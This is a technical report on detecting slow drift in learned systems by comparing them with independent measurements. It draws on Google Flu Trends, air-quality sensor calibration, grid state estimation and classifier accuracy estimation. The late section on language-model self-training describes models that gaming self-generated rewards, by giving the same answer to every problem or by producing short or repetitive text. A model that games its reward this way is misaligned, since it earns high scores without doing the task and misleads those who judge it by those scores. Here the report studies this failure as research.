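# Detecting slow drift in learned systems by comparison with independent measurements

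## What slow drift is, and why agreement does not rule it out

Slow drift is gradual growth in a system's error that is small at each step compared with the system's ordinary noise. This report covers learned systems, whose rule for turning inputs into estimates comes from fitting past data. Examples include a model that estimates flu from web searches and a calibration that turns a cheap sensor's signal into a concentration of particles. Slow drift is hard to notice because today's error looks much like yesterday's. It is even harder to notice with internal checks, which use only the system's own inputs, outputs, confidence or redundant parts, because parts that all share an error can still agree. Finding such an error requires an external reference, which is a measurement of the same quantity whose errors do not come from the system or from the sources of the system's errors.

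### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008 to estimate, from search frequency, what share of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness. Google's engineers compared the 50 million most common search queries with official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that followed those figures best (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). The official figures came from ILINet, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) network of nearly 3,000 healthcare providers that report each week how many patients they saw and how many of those had a fever with a cough or sore throat (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). The CDC publishes the result six days after the week ends and revises it as late reports arrive,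 whereas Flu Trends estimates were available almost immediately.

In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) starts from this episode, but the error had begun earlier. Their follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), points out that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was already about 65% above the CDC's. There was less flu then, so the absolute error was only a fifth of what it was a year later, and most of the attention went to the later season.

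Comparing the system's outputs with one another would not have revealed the error. Google published estimates for the whole country, for states and for some cities, and Olson and colleagues checked three levels against surveillance for the 2012–13 season. At the peak, Flu Trends put influenza-like illness at 10.6% of visits nationally, 13.0% in the Mid-Atlantic region and 12.7% in New York City. Surveillance gave 6.1%, 5.7% and 5.9%. The three estimates all indicated a very severe epidemic, and all were about double the surveillance figures, which is unsurprising because they came from one search engine and one method.

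Even a comparison with the reference can miss the fault if it uses the wrong measure. In that same season, the squared correlation between Flu Trends and surveillance (R², where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.86 at every level. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so doubling every value in one leaves it unchanged. In the spring of 2009, the national R² was 0.91 even though the model missed almost all of the influenza pandemic then under way. Google and CDC staff had earlier concluded from such correlations that the model performed well. They needed the gap, which is the system's estimate minus the reference measurement for the same case.

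The lesson from Google Flu Trends, which ended in 2015, needs some qualification. The CDC published its figures throughout, but Google's engineers chose not to feed earlier CDC reports into the model. Kandula and Shaman later corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC and Flu Trends figures, which removed 80% of the mean squared error for 2012–13. They also argue that critics had generalised from one unusual season. Outside that season, Flu Trends' mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's own provisional figures, which is worse but not disastrous. The error varied with the seasons rather than growing steadily, and a long run of misses in the same direction revealed the problem. ILINet is also an imperfect reference, since it counts visits to doctors and many people with flu never make one.

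### Where drift comes from

A system's error can grow because the world changes, the inputs or instruments change, or retraining or updates change the system itself. Flu Trends went through all three kinds of change.

In the spring of 2009, a new influenza virus spread out of season and mostly among young people. The engineers had fitted the model to ordinary winters, and Olson and colleagues calculated that its estimates of the first wave were 30 to 40 times too low. That failure was abrupt, but the world can also change slowly, as when people gradually change how they look for medical advice.

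The inputs changed because Google kept altering its search engine. The company reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that features like these raised the number of flu-related searches without any change in flu. It also argues that they explain the long overestimate better than alarming news coverage does, since the media panic of 2009 had not caused a similar error in the same model. This is an inference that outsiders could not test, because Google never released the list of search terms.

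Physical instruments change without anyone touching them. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), a survey, warns that calibrating a sensor before installation cannot prevent later drift, especially when the sensor stays out for years. Such ageing needs to be tested separately from sudden disturbances. In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) built one scenario for each, using six months of readings from low-cost and reference-grade sensors at five locations.

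Google's engineers revised the Flu Trends model in 2009, 2013 and 2014. Lazer and colleagues had both the old and the new output for six weeks around the 2013 revision. The new estimates were about 12% lower for the same weeks, so the difference did not come from a change in the amount of flu. The revision improved the estimates, although they were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks. A single revision causes a visible jump in the output, but if operators retrain a system every night, its output can shift by the same amount through changes too small to notice.

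A change in the data, whatever its source, can take two forms that call for different checks. The inputs can change, so that the system meets a different mix of cases from the mix in its training data, though each input still goes with the same truth. The relation between inputs and truth can also change, so that the same input now goes with a different truth. For example, if more people search for flu remedies because more people have flu, the inputs have changed, but if they search because of a news story, the relation has changed.

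Air-quality sensors are a clearer example of the second form. A low-cost particle sensor shines a laser through the air, measures the scattered light and converts it into an estimate of fine-particle mass. During a smoky month the readings are higher than usual, but a calibration whose training data included smoke still converts them correctly. The same calibration can fail in dust, whose larger particles scatter a different amount of light for their mass. *An evaluation of PurpleAir correction equations* (Jaffe et al.) found that near Owens Lake in California, where both smoke and dust occur, corrected readings were accurate in smoke but too low by a factor of five to six in dust. *Correction of PM2.5 Underestimation in Low-Cost Sensors under Elevated Dust Loading* (Kaur, Mangin and Kelly) reports the same weakness in the widely used Plantower sensor, so a whole network of devices containing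 it will read low together on a dusty day. A test on the inputs may still detect the change, since the ratio of small to large particles differs between dust and smoke, but only measuring the true mass can establish how wrong the converted value is.

### Shared error and separate error

Suppose several estimates of the same quantity are available at the same moment. The error of each one splits into a part that all of them have in common and a part of its own:

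estimate *i* = truth + shared error + separate error *i*

or, in symbols,

$$e_i = T + S + u_i.$$

Whether an error counts as shared depends on which estimates are compared. A fault common to every sensor of one make is a shared error in a network made up only of those sensors. When an instrument that works on a different principle is added, the same fault appears as a difference between its readings and theirs.

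Subtract one estimate from another and the truth and the shared error both drop out:

$$e_1 - e_2 = (T + S + u_1) - (T + S + u_2) = u_1 - u_2.$$

The result is the same whether *S* is zero or a hundred. This is true of every measure of agreement based on differences between estimates. It includes the standard deviation across a group, because each estimate's distance from the group average is its separate error minus the average separate error.

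Averaging does not help either. If the separate errors are independent of one another, have mean zero and have standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* estimates has a mean squared error of

$$S^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more estimates reduces the separate noise but not the shared error. With a shared error of 3 units and separate noise of 1 unit, the typical (root mean square) error is 3.06 units for three estimates and 3.00 for three hundred. The 297 extra sensors reduce the error by only 0.06 of a unit, but they make the confidence interval around the wrong value much narrower.

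This pattern appears in field trials. *Fine Particle Mass Monitoring with Low-Cost Sensors* describes long-term tests of 25 units of one low-cost sensor and 9 of another. After the researchers rejected several malfunctioning units, the remaining units of each type agreed closely with one another, but both types still needed correction to match regulatory-grade data.

The formula treats shared error as an amount added equally to every estimate, but real errors are often more complicated. If a calibration's scale drifts so that it multiplies every reading by too large a factor, it also multiplies the noise, and the spread between sensors widens a little. An internal check might detect that widening, but it can't detect a pure offset, which leaves the spread unchanged.

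### Three sensors and one calibration

*Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (2022) describes the usual way to calibrate a low-cost sensor, which is to place it beside a reference instrument, derive a function that maps the sensor's signal to the reference value, and then use the sensor without the reference. After that, unless someone brings the reference back, the sensor can be compared only with its neighbours.

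In this example, three such sensors are on one wall, and one learned calibration corrects all three. Each corrected reading has separate noise of 1 unit, which can stand for one microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The calibration is right at week 0. It then goes out of date, perhaps because the three sensors age in the same way, and the shared error grows by 0.1 unit a week. The table covers 30 weeks and uses separate errors of +1, 0 and −1, in varying order, to keep the arithmetic simple. It also includes a reference-grade monitor on the same wall, with errors small enough to ignore.

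| Week | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Reference monitor | Gap (average minus reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

By week 30 the sensors read 3 units too high, yet they agree with each other exactly as well as they did at the start. Their average does not reveal the drift, because real air quality changes by more than 3 units from week to week. The average shows slightly dirtier air at week 30 than at week 0, although the air is actually cleaner.

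The reference monitor measures the truth *T* without the shared error *S*, so subtracting its reading from the sensors' average cancels *T* and leaves a gap equal to *S* plus some noise. This works only as long as the monitor's own errors are unrelated to the calibration. Detection is also slow, because with three sensors the noise in the average is about 0.58 unit, nearly six times the weekly growth of the error. One week's gap is therefore weak evidence, and an alarm has to combine data from many weeks.

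In *Frequently Asked Questions for Reports on Air Sensor Performance Testing Protocols*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends a field test for new sensors with much the same layout, in which at least three identical sensors run within 20 metres of a reference monitor for at least 30 consecutive days. In 30 days the shared error in the example would reach only about 0.4 unit, well below the noise in a single reading, so a sensor can pass a sound test when new and still drift badly later.

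PurpleAir sensors are a real example. The common model contains two identical particle detectors, so each device has an internal check. *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors* (deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues, 2023) covers 11,932 devices. It flagged an hour's reading when the two detectors differed by more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre and by an unusually large percentage. The share of flagged readings rose to about 4% after four years, so the check did find detectors that had failed separately. The paper also compared corrected readings with nearby regulatory monitors and found an average drift of −0.12 micrograms per cubic metre a year, with a much larger bias after three and a half years. Comparing a device's two detectors with each other cannot reveal any part of that drift that they share.

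The average drift is far slower than in the example, where it would be about 5 units a year. It is also an average across very different climates, and climate affected how fast the sensors degraded. Only 151 devices, roughly one in eighty, were within 50 metres of a regulatory monitor, which was necessary to measure their drift.

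## Find out which errors the internal checks cannot see

The first step in building a check for slow drift is to list the existing checks and work out which errors would leave each one's result unchanged. For the three sensors on the wall, the only internal check is the spread between their readings, which stays the same if all three have an equal error. Most systems have more checks, which may compare readings with a fitted model, reject values that change too fast, or monitor a model's confidence. Algebra gives the undetectable errors exactly for some of these checks, but finding them for the rest takes experiments.

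### Residuals in a linear system

Electricity grids are a well-studied example, because a control centre has more meter readings than unknowns and can use the surplus to look for bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the standard linear model:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities (such as voltage angles), *e* is the list of meter errors, and *H* is a known matrix that converts any state of the grid into the readings it should produce. If the meters are equally precise, the least-squares estimate is

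$$\hat{x} = (H^T H)^{-1} H^T z,$$

which is the state whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. The control centre adds up the squares of the residuals and suspects a bad reading if the total exceeds a threshold. If the meter errors are independent and normal with variance *σ²*, the total divided by *σ²* follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so engineers can choose the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate they want.

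Suppose the readings now acquire an extra error of the form *Hc*, where *c* is any list of *n* numbers. The new estimate is

$$(H^T H)^{-1} H^T (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r.$$

The estimate moves by *c* and the residual does not change, because the faulty readings are exactly what the meters would have shown, with the same noise, if the true state had been *x* + *c*. No test on the residual can detect such an error, whatever the threshold. Liu and colleagues studied attackers who choose such errors on purpose, but the algebra is the same if the cause is ageing or a bad calibration.

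For three sensors that measure one quantity, *H* is a column of three ones, and *Hc* is the same offset *c* in every sensor. The estimate is the average of the readings, and the residuals are each reading's difference from that average. In week 30 of the earlier example, the readings were 12, 11 and 10, so the residuals were +1, 0 and −1, and their squares added up to 2. With noise of 1 unit and two degrees of freedom, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.99, so there was no alarm. The true value was 8. Correctly calibrated sensors would have read 9, 8 and 7, which give the same residuals.

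If only sensor A had been 3 units too high, the readings would have been 12, 8 and 7. The average is 9, the residuals are +3, −1 and −2, and their squares add up to 14, which is well above the threshold. A residual test is good at finding this sort of fault, but it is slow to detect even an error confined to one sensor if the error grows gradually. Without noise, an error of *d* in one sensor adds only ⅔*d*² to the sum of squares, so it must reach about 3 units to cross the threshold by itself. At 0.1 unit a week, that takes about 30 weeks. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves more generally that, with enough redundancy, a residual can detect errors confined to a few sensors, but that small errors are indistinguishable from noise.

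A correct sensor can also have the largest residual. If A and B are both 3 units too high and C is correct, the average is 2 units too high, and the residuals (ignoring noise) are +1, +1 and −2, so C looks the worst. According to Liu and colleagues, power engineers had this problem when they discarded the meter with the largest residual. They developed better ways to identify several related bad readings, but these methods still relied on the size of the residual to detect that anything was wrong.

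Every additional unknown that a system estimates from the same readings adds a column to *H* and usually another kind of undetectable error. Many robots, for example, estimate their position by combining a camera or laser scanner with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. They estimate the inertial sensor's bias at the same time. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova et al., 2026) explains that the software can attribute a disturbance to this bias. The residuals then stay small and the reported uncertainty looks reasonable while the estimated position is wrong.

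### Checks on how an output changes over time

Some checks flag sudden jumps or physically impossible changes in a system's recent history. A constant error usually passes such a check, because a car always reported one metre too far away still appears to move normally.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator. They added errors to the simulator's list of true positions and speeds for pedestrians and vehicles, then ran two checks on the result. A plausibility check predicted each object's next position from its speed and heading and flagged impossible movements. The other check compared the reported positions with raw returns from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

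| Error added | Plausibility check | Lidar check |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent position error | Detected none | Detected over 90% of errors of 0.4 m, using a grid with 0.2 m cells |
| Brief position error | Detected over 95% of errors above 0.4 m in one test | Similar to permanent errors, but about 90% at most where objects hid one another |
| Permanent speed error | Reliable only above 6 m/s | Detected none |
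| Brief speed error | Reliable above 2 m/s | Detected none |

The plausibility check could find large permanent speed errors because the reported speed no longer matched the change in reported position. But a permanent error of 4 m/s could pass both checks, even though Buerkle and colleagues considered speed errors of about 3 m/s dangerous. The plausibility check was also less effective at finding position errors that lasted several frames. Buerkle and colleagues did not test slow drift, but it should be at least as hard for this check to detect as a permanent error, because an offset that grows by a centimetre a second changes by only a millimetre between frames a tenth of a second apart.

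The lidar check worked because the errors were in the object list and the lidar data were still correct. In a car whose main perception system uses the same lidar, a misaligned sensor could shift both the object list and the data that the check compares it with.

Lanegger and colleagues tried to detect failures without a second source. Their monitor checks only an estimator's velocity output for the rapid jitter that often appears when it fails. They tested it on 23 minutes of outdoor flight by a drone running three estimators, based on a camera, a lidar and a radar. With one setting for all three, the monitor found about half of the failures, and 78% of its alarms were correct. Tuning it separately for each estimator raised the share of failures found to between 51% and 60%.

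This result is useful for such a simple monitor, but it depends on failures being jittery. Lanegger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth or slowly accumulating drift is difficult to detect this way. The camera-based estimator tended to degrade gradually, and the monitor found 45% of its failures when they set the threshold using only healthy data. They also had no true positions for these flights, so they mostly labelled an estimator as healthy if its velocity agreed with another's to within 0.2 m/s, and labelled segments by hand where several had clearly diverged. A smooth error shared by two estimators could therefore have counted as healthy, and the detection rates would not include it as a missed failure. On a separate recording with true positions, the monitor classified the camera-based estimator's condition correctly 85% of the time.

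### Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier assigns each input to a category. Measuring its accuracy normally requires labels, the correct categories for those inputs. Labels are often expensive or arrive late, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from inputs and outputs alone.

Comparing new inputs with the training inputs can reveal that something has changed, but estimating accuracy from that change requires an assumption about what stayed the same. This could be the relation between inputs and correct labels, as in *covariate shift*, where only the mix of inputs changes, or the inputs typical of each label, as in *label shift*, where the mix of labels changes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a pair of bell curves in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* to show that the two assumptions can give different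 accuracy estimates from the same data.

Suppose a classifier labels a patient as having flu whenever the patient has a fever. Among 1,000 past patients, 200 had flu, and 180 of those had a fever. Of the other 800, 80 had a fever. The classifier was therefore wrong about 20 + 80 = 100 patients, so its accuracy was 90%. Later the share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 58%. If this is label shift, 60% of patients now have flu, and the classifier is still 90% accurate. If it is covariate shift, perhaps because the clinic now attracts more feverish patients, flu is no more common among those patients than before, and the accuracy falls to 81%. A test on the inputs detects the rise in fever in both cases but cannot distinguish between them.

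Another approach uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. This approach assumes that the classifier stays well calibrated on new data. Two variants relax that assumption a little. *Difference of confidences* starts from the accuracy on old labelled data and subtracts any fall in average confidence since then, which works if the classifier's overconfidence stays constant. *Thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues proposed, sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of old cases above it equals the old accuracy. The share of new cases above the same cut-off is then the estimate of the new accuracy, which works only if that cut-off is still the right one.

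Disagreement between models can also be used to estimate their error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images, changing only the random starting point or the order of the data. The two networks disagreed on about the same share of new images as each got wrong, with the error typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. The match is surprising because two networks that make identical mistakes never disagree.

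The explanation again depends on calibration, this time across many training runs. Suppose there are two categories, and a fraction *q* of runs choose the first one for a certain group of images. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the first category is also correct for a fraction *q* of those images, the correct labels are distributed like the output of one more run, so a random run is wrong with the same probability, *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*. If every run wrongly chooses the first category, *q* is 1 and the disagreement is zero, however high the error rate is.

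Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many kinds of change, after recalibrating each classifier on its old data. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for three of them.

| Method | Newly collected photographs | Product reviews | Objects of subtypes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 2.4 | 29.9 |
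| Difference of confidences | 5.8 | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| Disagreement | 6.2 | 17.9 | 29.6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 2.2 | 1.6 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence was accurate enough to be useful in the first two cases. In the third, where the new objects were unfamiliar kinds within familiar categories, every method was off by at least 20 points. Nothing in the new data indicated which case applied.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) also weakened the case for disagreement in a later paper, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They trained 25 networks on one set of images and tested them on similar images and on a set that included images from another source. In both tests, calibration deteriorated as disagreement increased, so the assumption of calibration was weakest where a warning would matter most. They also point out that the argument is circular, because checking calibration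 on new data requires labels, and someone with labels can measure the error directly. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement in their tests, and their calibration measures did not explain why. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when it is a poor measure of accuracy.

### Two worlds with the same inputs and outputs

Refining these methods cannot remove the need for an assumption. In two possible worlds with different correct answers, the same classifier could have the same training, process the same 1,000 inputs, and produce the same outputs with the same confidence. Yet 900 of its answers could be correct in the first world and only 600 in the second.

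An internal check can use only what the two worlds have in common, so it must give the same result in both. An accuracy estimate of 90% would be 30 points too high in the second world. An estimate of 75% would be wrong by 15 points in both, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. Training more copies of the model does not help, since their outputs would also be the same in both worlds.

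Garg and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be known only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine the probability of each label given each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. An assumption such as covariate shift rules out one of the worlds, which may be the real one if the assumption is false.

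By contrast, a modest number of true labels is enough to tell the two worlds apart easily. In a random sample of 100 cases, about 90 answers would be correct in the first world and about 60 in the second, with standard errors of 3 and 5 points.

The argument proves that such failures are possible, not that they are common. In practice, a model often becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, which is why the methods in the table sometimes work. How often these methods fail depends on the system and the task, and has to be measured by experiment.

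### Agreement on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tests the common practice of asking one language model the same question many times and taking its most frequent answer. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 64 times. For more than half of the questions, the most frequent of the 64 answers was less likely to be correct than a single answer, although this method slightly raised average accuracy.

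High agreement was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most frequent answer was correct 53% of the time, compared with 28% when between half and three-quarters agreed. For Llama the figures were 29% and 33%, so answers with greater agreement were no more likely to be correct. Bahuguna then used agreement to decide when to vote. The system accepted an answer if at least six of the eight initial answers agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote among 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about 0.1 percentage points below always voting, but it needed roughly a third fewer answers.

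A similar rule based on entropy also failed to improve accuracy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each word or word fragment it produces, and Bahuguna averaged it over the whole response. That average covered about 600 words and fragments, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna therefore measured Qwen's confidence at the answer itself. Across all questions, 82% of correct responses were highly confident, compared with 76% of incorrect ones. Among responses to the same question, however, there was no detectable difference, so confidence did not help to choose between conflicting answers.

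These were small models on very hard questions, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing. Bahuguna also cites a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026) of much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. These models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their wrong answers stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the question. Neither experiment measured drift over time, but both show that a model can repeat the same wrong answer even without being trained to give consistent answers.

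### What internal checks are good for

Internal checks are worth keeping because they are fast, need little computation and are available for every case. On a desktop processor, Buerkle and colleagues' lidar check took 12 milliseconds on average, and their plausibility check took 5 milliseconds for about 30 objects. A car needs warnings that quickly, and few external references could provide them.

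Internal checks are also good at finding a single faulty part, such as a failed particle detector or a meter with bad wiring. Catching these faults early makes the external comparison easier too, because they would otherwise add noise to the gap. But a long period without internal alarms is not evidence that the system is accurate.

### A short audit

The following procedure identifies the errors that the existing checks would miss.

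1. **List what each check uses.** Write down the readings, outputs and fitted parameters that go into it. Two checks with different names may depend on the same sensor or calibration.
2. **Write down the assumption behind each check.** Examples are that the sensors fail independently, that the lidar is aligned, or that the classifier is still well calibrated. Note whether anyone has tested the assumption on recent data with known answers.
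3. **Work out the undetectable errors where the check has a formula.** For a least-squares residual, they are all the errors of the form *Hc*. For other formulas, start with the same offset in every part, then try the same percentage error.
4. **Add artificial errors to stored data and rerun the other checks.** Include a slow ramp as well as a sudden jump, and continue it for months of data if the real drift could last that long. If the system adjusts its own parameters, let it do so during the test, since it may absorb the ramp.
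5. **Compare what the checks detect with what would cause harm.** For each kind of error, record the smallest size that any check reliably detects and how long detection takes. Use the known size of the artificial error to score the result, since agreement between parts of the system could hide the same fault.
6. **List the harmful errors that remain.** An external reference has to be able to measure these. For the three sensors on the wall, the main one is a common offset in the particle concentration, so the reference must measure the concentration itself, using something other than the shared calibration.

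## When the system is trained on its own agreement

In the examples so far, drift left the agreement between a system's parts roughly unchanged. But when developers make agreement the goal of training, agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

One such method is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who know the correct answer to each question can reward the answers that match it. Developers who don't know it can have the model answer each question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The updated model then produces new answers, and the most frequent of these is treated as correct in the next round.

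This method relies on the most frequent answer usually being right. On the hard science questions Bahuguna studied, the most frequent answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

### How one update changes the answers

Suppose the majority answer has probability *p* before an update and *q* after it. Training tries to increase the reward, but it also applies a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a constant *β*. Since every response that leads to the majority answer gets the same reward, the best update maximises

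$$q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Solving for *q* gives the formula that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use to explain this kind of training (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards):

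$$q = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor, whether those answers are right or wrong. For example, suppose *β* is 1, a wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the right answer has 35%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 25%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer (agreement) | Right answer (accuracy) | Other wrong answers |
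|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

After three updates, the wrong answer has gained 53 percentage points, 31 of them from the right answer. If the answer that began at 40% had been right, the agreement column would be the same, but accuracy would have reached 93%.

The table shows an idealised process in which each update reaches the optimum for the current vote. Real training usually makes one small adjustment per vote, so a single row of the table could take many updates. The calculation also measures the penalty from the current model each time. If the penalty were always measured from the original model and *β* stayed at 1, the process would stop at 64%. In practice the penalty is often too weak to stop it there. The experiments described next used a coefficient of 0.001, which would barely constrain the model.

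The vote is also noisy. With 32 sampled answers, the right answer in this example would beat the leading wrong one in about a third of the first votes, and each win would make the next more likely. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the same feedback as a race between the leading answers.

### What happened in training runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, on its own majority votes. For each update, the model generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems. One training set, DAPO, contained 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. The researchers measured accuracy on separate problems from two American competitions, the AIME and the AMC.

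On DAPO, held-out accuracy at first rose about as quickly as it did with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while accuracy with true labels kept improving slowly. The model's reward from its own votes jumped at about the time its accuracy collapsed, and so did its KL divergence from the original model. After the collapse, the model produced essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

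The update formula can't explain this collapse by itself, because it treats each question separately. Under the formula, questions with a correct majority would end up at 100% accuracy, so average accuracy would level off near that of the original majority vote. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, and a model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. This shortcut can replace correct majority answers with wrong ones, as well as reinforce majorities that were already wrong.

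He and colleagues tested whether a different reward would avoid the problem. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with five rewards that use only the model's own outputs and probabilities.

| Reward | What scores highly | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Concentrated predictions for each next word | Gradual decline |
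| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty at each word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per word | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the words, and each extra word makes the product smaller. The two entropy rewards use averages, which a model can improve by adding predictable, repeated text.

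Tuning delayed these failures. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on a single problem therefore mostly strengthened the initial preference, as the formula also predicts for a majority vote.

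### Agreement between different versions of a chart

Self-training without reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to draw each dataset as a chart in eight styles. A question about the data had the same correct answer for all eight charts, and the program could calculate that answer exactly. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to give its own most frequent answer. They trained it on 250 examples from five chart types and kept pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes for testing.

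In all five runs, agreement rose on the held-out chart types and accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped by 8.4 to 18.8 percentage points for answers to a single chart and by 10.4 to 27.2 points for the majority vote. On the chart types used in training, the majority vote also became less accurate in every run, although the accuracy of single answers rose slightly in two.

A common test of a confidence score would have missed this decline. The test measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. When agreement was used as the score, this measure rose on the held-out charts in every run, by between 0.009 and 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement had become better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, even though fewer of the answers were correct.

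Khanbayov and Kurban also explain when agreement can prove that an answer is correct. Suppose no single wrong answer ever has more than 62% of the combined probability of all wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have more than 62% of the total probability, and any answer that does must be correct. The limit depends on how widely the model's errors are spread, which can't be measured without known answers.

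Training a system on its own agreement makes the limit out of date. In the worked example, the leading wrong answer starts with 40 of the wrong answers' 65 points, so the limit is about 62%. After one full update, that answer's share of all answers is 64%, so it would be certified as correct under the old limit. The limit for the updated model is 81%, and it rises to 97% after three updates.

This experiment used one model, artificial charts and one fine-tuning configuration, and the size of the decline varied a lot between runs. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos had earlier reported that a similar method, used with ordinary images, improved performance on nine benchmarks. The two studies used different models and ways of combining answers, so the chart result shows that the method can fail but not how often it does.

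### When self-training improves a model

The early gains in these experiments are large. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, held-out accuracy peaked at roughly twice the original model's on all three training sets. On two of the sets, this peak matched the peak from training with true labels, within statistical uncertainty. On the third, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance with labels.

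Rewards based on the reasoning as well as the final answer have also worked well. Zhang and colleagues rewarded responses whose intermediate steps pointed consistently towards their own final answer, and also rewarded exploring less predictable steps. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% after one standard form of training on true answers.

Wrong votes don't necessarily ruin a batch of training questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains the success of majority voting in terms of whether the difference between the vote's reward and another reward source has a component shared across the batch. As with the three sensors on the wall, averaging over a large batch leaves only the shared part.

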